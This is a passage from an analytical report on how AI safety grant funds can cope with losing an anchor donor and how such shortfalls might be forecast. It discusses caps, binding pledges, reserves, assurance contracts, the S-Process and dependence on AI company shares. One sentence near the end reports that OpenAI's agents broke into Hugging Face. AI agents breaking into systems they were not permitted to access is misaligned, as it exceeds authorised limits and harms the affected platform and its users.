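Assessed contributions do best in the table because the formula makes the six remaining members owe the missing $4 million, raising each one's bill from $1 million to $1.67 million. If two more members then leave, the other four owe $2.5 million each. Members can anticipate this, so an international body that loses a large payer may cut its budget instead, as UNESCO did after 2011. A formula also gives members a reason to keep the budget small, since each owes a share of whatever they agree on. It also needs a treaty or something like one, and even with a treaty, the Multilateral Fund never collected some of what its members owed.

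The United Nations limits its dependence on any one country by capping each member's share of its regular budget at 22%. Shares are otherwise based mainly on national income.

A donor can also cap its own share of a fund. Under a 2003 law that Congress has renewed several times, American contributions to the Global Fund can't exceed 33% of the total from all sources. The cap works like a match, since every $2 from others allows about $1 from the United States. In 2004 the United States held back part of its contribution because other donors had not given enough.

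Under the same cap, one donor's cut can also reduce what another donor may give. Other donors have pledged about $8.04 billion for 2026–2028, which would cap the American contribution at about $3.96 billion, roughly $640 million less than the United States has pledged. While the cap binds, the United Kingdom's £150 million cut also lowers the American maximum by about £74 million. The final amounts will depend on what donors pay.

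The cap would not have helped the fund in the table. The anchor could have given only $3 million alongside the others' $6 million, so the fund would have granted $9 million a year before the exit and $6 million afterwards, the same as without the cap. A cap reduces the drop by shrinking the fund in advance, unless it persuades other donors to give more. At Coefficient Giving, donors other than Good Ventures supplied about $200 million in 2025, so a one-third cap would have limited Good Ventures to about $100 million and cut the total from more than $1 billion to about $300 million.

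A better version would cap how much of the anchor's money the fund spends. The fund in the example could accept all $4 million a year, spend $3 million and save the rest. After four years it would have the $4 million reserve in the table.

### Binding pledges that a fund can borrow against

A legally binding pledge requires a donor to keep paying until the pledge ends, even if the donor loses interest. Investors may also lend against it. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation has raised money for Gavi this way since 2006. Governments sign binding pledges, some lasting twenty years or more, and the facility sells bonds backed by them. Gavi spends the proceeds on vaccines, and the governments' yearly payments go towards repaying the bonds.

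If the anchor in the example had made a binding pledge of $4 million a year for ten years, investors who wanted 4% interest would lend the fund about $32 million against those payments. The fund could grant that money early, and the anchor couldn't take it back if it changed its mind in the third year. But the anchor's $40 million would go to the investors, so interest would use up about a fifth of the pledge. The fund would also get nothing more from the anchor for ten years, so if it granted the $32 million quickly, it would face the same gap later.

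Investors accept this arrangement because governments rarely default. A philanthropist's promise is riskier, because if the donor goes bankrupt, even a fund with a binding pledge has to claim its money alongside the other creditors. Some philanthropic promises are also too vague for a fund to plan its budget. Jan Beckers's promise of €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund would provide €16.7 million a year if paid over three years and €7.1 million a year if paid over seven.

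### Reserves and endowments

With a $4 million reserve, the fund in the table can shrink over two years instead of at once. To build that reserve in four years, it must hold back a tenth of its grants each year, so some research starts late or never. Unspent money can build up much further, as at the Long-Term Future Fund, whose closing balance was about three times what it had granted in 2025.

An endowment is a reserve large enough for its investment returns to support a fund. To replace $4 million a year at a 4% return, the example fund would need $100 million, which is 25 years of the anchor's gifts. Endowments suit permanent institutions better than a field where people want results within a few years.

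A fund's choice of investments matters as much as the size of its reserve. The health foundation Wellcome owned a whole drug company and sold its shares in stages between 1986 and 1995, so its income no longer depended on one business. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is still largely a stake in OpenAI. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI too. If a fund put its $4 million reserve into AI shares and they fell by 80%, it would have $800,000 left at about the time its donors cut back.

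One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter much, because money would be worth less to the field after a crash. That is plausible if a crash means AI progress has slowed and safety research has become less urgent. But share prices can fall while the technology keeps improving, and a laboratory may have to dismiss its staff in either case.

### Notice and tapered exits

A notice period requires a donor to warn the fund before stopping payments, and a taper requires the donor to reduce them in steps. In the table, the fund receives $4 million after the announcement with a year's notice and $6 million with the taper. Philip Morris's final payment to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World served a similar purpose as a single lump sum.

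A notice clause has to cover payments as well as membership. UNESCO's rules delay a member's departure, so the American withdrawal announced in July 2025 takes effect only at the end of December 2026. The rule did not help in 2011, when the United States stopped paying but remained a member.

Donors may pledge less, or for a shorter time, if leaving is expensive. A taper can also make other donors slower to replace the lost money. In the economic model with one rich donor and two small ones, the small donors gave nothing after the rich donor halved its gift, and began to give only when it left. Managers would therefore do better to use the taper period to plan cuts and look for new donors than to assume that existing donors will make up each reduction. Open Philanthropy's 2023 match was a taper whose size depended on other donors' gifts, and only one of the two funds had filled its match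 by that December.

### Rounds that start only if enough donors join

An effectiveness clause brings a replenishment into force only once donors have committed a set share of the money, so no donor has to pay into a fund that is too small to work. The Green Climate Fund's first round had such a clause, with a threshold of half the sum pledged at its November 2014 conference. It crossed the threshold three weeks after its deadline, when Japan signed.

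The clause can leave money unspent. In the last row of the table, six donors are ready to give $6 million, but the round needs $7 million and never starts. A high threshold can also let the anchor donor block a round alone. Good Ventures supplies about four-fifths of Coefficient's money, so it could block any round there with a threshold above about one fifth. With a threshold of 50%, the United States could not have blocked the Green Climate Fund's first round alone, because it had pledged only 29%.

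An assurance contract is a promise that binds only if enough other people make the same promise. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. Each resident gains 900 if everyone helps, and 950 if the others build the dike while he stays at home. If he helps and the others don't, the dike fails and he loses 100. Each resident therefore does better by staying at home, whether or not the others help.

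Now suppose the mayor promises to start only if every resident agrees to help. Nobody can waste effort or get a dike without helping. But a resident who expects someone else to refuse gains nothing by agreeing, so the project can still fail if residents are pessimistic. With 25 residents, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million possible equilibria (outcomes in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice), and the town gets its dike in only one.

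*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) reaches a more optimistic result. In its game, people offer any amount towards a streetlight, and a collector builds it if the offers cover the cost and refunds them if they don't. Suppose the light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. If both offer nothing, neither gains by changing, because that neighbour would have to pay the whole cost alone. But no sensible neighbour offers more than 0.6, so an offer below 0.4 can never succeed. Offering 0.4 risks nothing, because the light is worth more than that and the money is refunded if the appeal fails. Once both neighbours reason this way, their equilibrium offers add up to exactly 1.

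This provision-point result, named after the sum that triggers the project, assumes that people know how much the others value it and that there is only one target. Suppose the neighbours could buy two lights for 2.3 or one for 1, and each values the first at 1 and the second at 0.7. Buying both is best for them jointly. But if their offers add up to 2.3, at least one neighbour is paying more than 1. That neighbour could cut the offer by 1 and lose only the second light, worth 0.7, so no set of offers that funds both lights is stable.

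In a single appeal for as much safety research as possible, a small cut in one gift never causes a large loss, so donors can trim their gifts with little consequence. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting for one light at a time. A fund that has lost its anchor donor could similarly run one appeal to keep a laboratory's core team and a second for its new projects.

### Paying donors when an appeal fails

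Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract removes the danger of pessimism by paying people who agreed to give if the appeal fails. An example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) has a project worth $100 to each contributor, who would pay $80 for it. Suppose there are ten of them, the project costs $800, all ten must accept, and the organiser promises a $5 bonus to everyone who accepted if it falls through. One person's gains are then:

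| | All nine others accept | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $20 | $5 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Signing up is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better for each donor whatever the others do. Even someone who expects the appeal to fail has a reason to sign up, because they would collect the bonus if it did, so pessimism no longer causes failure. If everyone reasons this way, the appeal succeeds and the organiser never pays a bonus.

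Signing is always the best choice only if the contract needs everyone to sign. If nine signatures were enough and each signer paid $89, a person who expected nine others to sign would do better to refuse and benefit without paying. Tabarrok shows that such a contract can still succeed, with exactly the required number signing. A bigger difficulty is that people's valuations of the project are private. If each person's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, an organiser who sets the most profitable terms succeeds only about half the time, even when the project costs nothing. A nonprofit organiser could ask for less and succeed more often. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* gives similar reasons to doubt that these contracts can raise much money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the project above some minimum.

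Laboratory tests support the basic idea. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) studied bonuses proportional to each person's offer. In theory, the project always goes ahead if the total bonus is no larger than the project's net value, which is $200 in the ten-person example. *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas) found that paying bonuses only to early contributors led people to give sooner and made appeals succeed more often. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment where a sale needed several owners to agree. In the second half of the sessions, groups with a bonus reached the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without one.

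A departing donor could pay for such a bonus as its last gift. The anchor in the example could ask the six others to raise their gifts from $1 million to $1.5 million, and promise $50,000 to each one that agrees if any of the others refuses. This would cost the anchor nothing if all six agreed and at most $250,000 if they didn't. Large AI safety funders know one another's priorities fairly well, which suits the theory. But a bonus only reassures donors that already think the work is worth the extra $500,000, and a foundation may hardly notice $50,000.

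### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

Tallinn offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons through an assurance contract without a bonus. The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, listed about $14 million from other funders, including about $5 million from Moskovitz. If Moskovitz had withdrawn, the others' total would have dropped to about $9.3 million, just under the amount Tallinn's condition required. The round could then have lost Tallinn's $10 million too, and shrunk from about $24 million to $9 million. In the end the platform expected to grant about $45 million, so the condition was unlikely to fail.

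A match that scales with other funders' contributions is less fragile than an all-or-nothing condition. According to Manifund, Tallinn has promised at least $5 million for a prize to encourage AI companies to inspect one another's security, plus up to $5 million more, at $1 for every $2 from other funders. If another funder withdraws $2 million that Tallinn had matched, the prize loses that money and $1 million of his match, but keeps the rest of his contribution.

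Lightcone Commons divides the money using an adapted version of the S-Process, which Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund uses. Evaluators first read applications and rank the projects, noting how much each should get before the next becomes equally worthwhile. Each funder then makes a similar ranking of projects, evaluators whose choices it wants to follow, or both. When several funders want to support the same project, the software divides the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

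Suppose funder A has $200,000 and funder B has $100,000. Both think project Alpha should get $150,000 before anything else. A pays $100,000 and B pays $50,000. A's remaining $100,000 goes to its second choice, Beta, and B's remaining $50,000 goes to Gamma.

If B thinks Alpha should get only $90,000, A pays $60,000 of that and B pays $30,000. A then pays the other $60,000 alone. B could therefore save $20,000 for Gamma by pretending to care less about Alpha. Lightcone Commons describes this temptation on its website, saying that every funder wants to go last because the others may already have paid for the projects they all like. *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, written by one of the evaluators, argues that funders can't game the system much without making it obvious.

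If A leaves before the round closes, the software recalculates and gives B's whole $100,000 to Alpha, leaving Beta and Gamma with nothing. This doesn't replace A's money, but Alpha, which both funders rated highest, keeps two thirds of its grant. Three quarters of the loss falls on the projects that only one funder wanted.

At the end of a round, every funder can respond to the others' changes, and the round closes only when all of them approve their final grants. They then have two months to pay. If a funder fails to pay, the platform bars it from all later rounds and tries to find a replacement. The ban should deter a funder that wants to return, but it has little effect on one that is leaving the field or has gone bankrupt. Between rounds, invited grantors can pay a project immediately and recover the money from whatever the next round awards the project, which can keep a small team going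 for a few weeks.

The procedure costs funders up to 5% in fees and takes a lot of evaluators' time. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, evaluators had a suggested 30 hours to review more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes for each. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip subjects they don't know. Its funders promise nothing beyond the current round, so a grantee can't count on them for next year's salaries.

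A fund's rankings remain useful after its money runs out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for, for other donors to take up.

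## How can one forecast a shortfall in an AI safety fund?

To decide how large a reserve to keep, managers need a rough idea of how likely a shortfall is and how big it would be. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to estimate because nobody has measured how often anchor donors leave AI safety funds. The examples below therefore use assumed numbers except where they cite a source.

### Fixing the question

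A forecaster can't say whether a fund will run short without first choosing a benchmark, a date and a source for the figures. Suppose a grantee wants to know whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round will shrink in 2027. The fund announced a 2026 total of $64.58 million on 30 September and had revised it to $63.13 million by mid-October, according to Manifund. A 2027 round of $64 million would be smaller than the first figure but larger than the second.

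Coefficient Giving's public lists also change. The 2025 total for one of its funds fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants. A better question for the grantee to forecast is whether, on 31 December 2027, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website will show less than $63.13 million for its 2027 main round.

### The basic calculation

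Suppose a fund's anchor donor has a 15% chance of leaving each year. The chance that it leaves within three years is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. If it supplies half the budget and other donors replace 30% of the lost money, its exit would cut the budget by 50% × 70%, or 35%. The expected loss is therefore 39% × 35%, or about 14% of the budget.

That figure is for the third year's budget. The expected loss over all three years together is only about 9.5%, even if every exit happens at the start of a year, because a donor that leaves in the third year has already paid for two years.

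The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Chance of exit in three years | Drop if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 35% | 14% |
| Yearly chance of exit is 5% | 14% | 35% | 5% |
| Yearly chance of exit is 30% | 66% | 35% | 23% |
| Donor supplies 25% of the budget | 39% | 18% | 7% |
| Donor supplies 80% of the budget | 39% | 56% | 22% |
| Others replace nothing | 39% | 50% | 19% |
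| Others replace 70% | 39% | 15% | 6% |
| Others cut their own gifts by a fifth of the lost sum | 39% | 60% | 23% |

The donor's share is the easiest input to find, and the replacement rate is the hardest because other donors' responses in past cases range from cutting their own gifts to covering the whole loss.

If the fund normally grants $10 million a year, it has a 61% chance of still having $10 million in the third year and a 39% chance of having $6.5 million. Managers who budget for the expected loss will plan to grant the average, $8.65 million, and will either leave $1.35 million unspent or be $2.15 million short.

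An average replacement rate can also hide the worst outcomes. Suppose that after an exit the other donors are equally likely to replace 80% of the lost money, to replace 30% of it, or to cut their own gifts by a fifth of the lost amount. The average is still 30% and the expected loss is still 14%, but the fund has a 13% chance of losing 60% of its budget. A laboratory that would have to close after such a cut should give more weight to that chance than to the expected loss.

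### Where the chance of exit comes from

A list of funds that lost their anchor donors can't be used to calculate how often such donors leave, because it omits the funds whose donors stayed. One can instead start from a single donor's record. If the donor hasn't left in n years, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that it will leave next year as 1/(n + 2). The rule assumes that, before anyone looked at the record, every yearly chance from 0% to 100% was equally likely.

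Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that its interest in AI safety began about ten years ago. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz have kept giving since then. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that they stop is 1 in 12 (8%) in the next year and 3 in 14 (21%) within three years. They supply about four-fifths of Coefficient's money, so if other donors replaced 30% of the loss, the expected loss over three years would be about 12% of Coefficient's funding.

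An estimated one-in-five chance that Coefficient's main backers are about to leave is probably too high, because the rule ignores everything else known about the donor, including how quickly Coefficient is increasing its AI safety grants. The calculation is more useful as a check on a forecaster who feels certain that a long-standing donor will stay.

### Donors who fall together

A fund with two large donors looks safer than a fund with one, but how much safer depends on whether the same event could drive both away.

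Suppose two donors each supply 40% of a fund's budget, and each has a 30% chance of leaving within three years. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance that both leave is 30% × 30%, or 9%. Suppose instead that both made their money from AI shares, and there is a 20% chance of a crash. Each donor has a 90% chance of leaving if there is a crash and a 15% chance if there isn't. Each donor's overall chance of leaving is still 30% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%), but the chance that both leave doubles to 18%.

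| Who leaves | Budget lost | Unrelated donors | Donors exposed to the same crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 49% | 58% |
| One | 40% | 42% | 24% |
| Both | 80% | 9% | 18% |
| **Expected loss** | | **24%** | **24%** |

The expected loss is the same for both pairs if donors don't replace each other's money, because each donor is as likely to leave as before. If a donor that stays makes up half of what the other gave, the expected loss falls to 16% for the unrelated donors but only to 19% for the pair exposed to the crash, because those two are more likely to both leave.

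### How much of the money depends on AI companies

Much of the new money AI safety groups hope for would come from the wealth of AI companies and their staff. Berger told Smith that new giving from this source could reach about $40 billion a year in the United States, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI went public and donors spent 10% of their charitable assets each year. He also said that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much of that money it would receive.

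The 10% is uncertain. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, pointed out in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that wealthy people have tended to give away about 1–1.5% of their wealth a year. The comparison may be unfair, since people give away money already set aside for charity faster than the rest of their wealth. Reich also suggested that 10% might be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to wait.

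AI safety will get only part of the total. If charitable assets are $400 billion, donors spend 10% of them a year and a tenth of that goes to AI safety, the field gets $4 billion a year. If donors spend 1.5% and a twentieth of that goes to AI safety, it gets $300 million, about a sixth of what Manifund expects funders to give in 2026. Both figures would rise or fall with share prices.

By early December 2026 only one of the two companies, Anthropic, had listed. Its shares began trading on 19 November after an offering of 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026) at $83 each. The price dropped below $83 at one point but closed at a record $126 on 4 December, valuing the company at about $1.66 trillion, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026).

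OpenAI announced a confidential IPO filing in June, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). It hopes to list in 2027 but has set no date. It ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal target, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reported. It had also cut the valuation it wanted from investors, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the company in May, according to Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). If it still does, the lower valuation alone took $39 billion off the paper value of its stake, although the stake is worth more than the $220 billion it was in May.

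Anthropic's giving moves with its share price in the same way. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and the company's match were together worth $156 billion at about $95 a share, and calculates that they would be worth $136 billion at $83. At $126, the same arithmetic gives about $207 billion. These figures leave out the seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares, which the company describes in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

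None of this money can help a fund that runs short this winter. Most holders can't sell their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, so many employees will have to wait until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of theirs. The company's charitable fund has no timetable for paying out.

### Do AI fortunes rise and fall together?

The Nasdaq, an index heavy with technology companies, fell more than 11% between early October and 19 November, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It fell another 2.4% on 4 December because of news about OpenAI's revenue. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 7.8% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, lost 12.2%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

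Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% the same day. One analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* thought customers were switching between AI companies rather than giving up on AI. If so, Anthropic gains some of what OpenAI loses, and a fund backed by donors from both companies has some protection. It would have much less if customers stopped paying for AI altogether. One day's trading isn't enough to establish how closely the two companies' values are linked, but it is a reason not to treat their donors as a single source of funding.

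Older donors also have some ties to this new wealth. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies just as the case for that scrutiny grew stronger. Redwood Research, which depends on grants from Coefficient, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's response to missing its revenue target gives the argument some support. Its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that most projects should aim for results within about six months, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). A company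 under that kind of pressure may spend less on safety work that earns nothing, which would make outside researchers more important.

### Existing forecasts

There seems to be no public forecast or prediction market on whether a particular AI safety fund will fall short. The closest forecasts are of how much AI wealth will reach the field as a whole.

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, maintains a model that forecasts how much AI wealth will reach AI safety and effective altruist causes. In September 2026 the model's middle estimate was $0.83 billion by the end of 2027, with an 80% range of $0.16–3.0 billion (*Live models & dashboards of anticipated ~AI-wealth going to ~EA*). Even this wide range may be too narrow, because it comes from the model's own assumptions and not from a record of past forecasts. The Unjournal also warns in its post that AI tools generated most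 of the material.

Another model, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, gives a figure of $6.84 billion a year for AI safety alone. It is a scenario, not a forecast, and in it much of the money becomes available only in 2028, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the lower figure. An organisation that hired staff in 2027 because it expected the $6.84 billion could run out of money before any of it arrived.

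FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* estimates what individual groups would achieve with different amounts of extra money. Its forecast for AI Digest, which runs public demonstrations of AI systems, assumes the group will survive with or without a new grant, partly because Coefficient supports it. That assumption is reasonable for a donor deciding on one grant, but a forecast that assumes the anchor donor's support will continue can't help estimate what happens if that donor leaves.

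### Warning signs that anyone can check

Manifund's bulletin records many small changes at AI safety funders. Several could be early signs of a shortfall, though all of them could have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Case, as of 1 November 2026 | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing payout reports | The Long-Term Future Fund published no written report on grants after March 2024 | Too few staff to write one |
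| Late awards | Schmidt Sciences had named no winners from two safety calls with decisions due in the summer | A vacancy at the top of the programme |
| Staff departures | Michael Belinsky, who led that programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July | The new employer pays better or gives more |
| Paused programmes | The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, stopped taking PhD fellowship applications for the autumn | It is redesigning the programme |
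| Grants announced but not listed | The OpenAI Foundation had not named the recipients of more than $130M | A small team still finishing contracts |
| Pledges without signed agreements | Anthropic's founders can revoke theirs | They can't sell most of their shares yet |

A late announcement can easily be mistaken for a sign of a shortfall. Lightcone Commons expected recommendations for its first round around 23 October and had published none by 1 November. But one applicant, the prediction platform Manifold Markets, had already said that the funders had agreed to give it $275,000, so the round had evidently gone ahead.

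A warning sign should raise a forecast more the more common it is at funds about to shrink than at other funds. Suppose a forecaster gives a fund a 15% chance of a large cut next year, and awards run late at 60% of funds about to make such a cut and at 30% of other funds. Among 1,000 funds with the same 15% chance, 90 would have late awards and be about to cut, and 255 would have late awards but not be about to cut. A late award therefore raises the chance of a large cut to 90 out of 345, or 26%.

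If a staff departure is as strong a sign of a shortfall as late awards, counting both raises the chance from 26% to 41%. But if the Schmidt Sciences programme's awards are late because Belinsky left, the two signs are one piece of evidence, and the forecaster should stay near 26%.

### Decisions that will test an estimate

Lightcone Commons plans to close its second round in mid-December 2026. The first was expected to grant about $45 million, and there are reasons to expect less from the second. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $2 million to the first round, but it is closing and won't give again. Moskovitz offered $10 million over the first year if the first round went well, and about half of that could already be gone. The platform also wants to move to monthly rounds, which would make each one smaller even if donors gave the same amount over the year. Forecasting its total for 2027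 would therefore be a better test of whether donors are staying than comparing two rounds.

The Transformative AI Fund's first report is due before the end of 2026. If the report covers income as well as grants, it should show how much the fund has raised beyond its starting grant. Schmidt Sciences' awards for research on how AI systems interact were due in the autumn, and their timing will show whether a third call for proposals has also been delayed.

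In spring 2027, many Anthropic employees will be free to sell or donate most of their shares. Some smaller donors may have given more in 2026 because they expect this. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the donor Jeff Kaufman's reasoning that a dollar is worth more to a charity before a lot of new money arrives than after. A fund that received such early gifts could see donations drop in 2027 even if no donor has lost interest, so a forecaster should compare 2027 donations with those from 2025 as well as 2026.

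A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. Someone who gives each of twelve funds a 15% chance of losing its anchor donor in 2027 should expect about two exits, but has a 14% chance of seeing none if the donors' decisions are unrelated. If most of the donors depend on the same few companies, a year with no exits and a year with many are both more likely.
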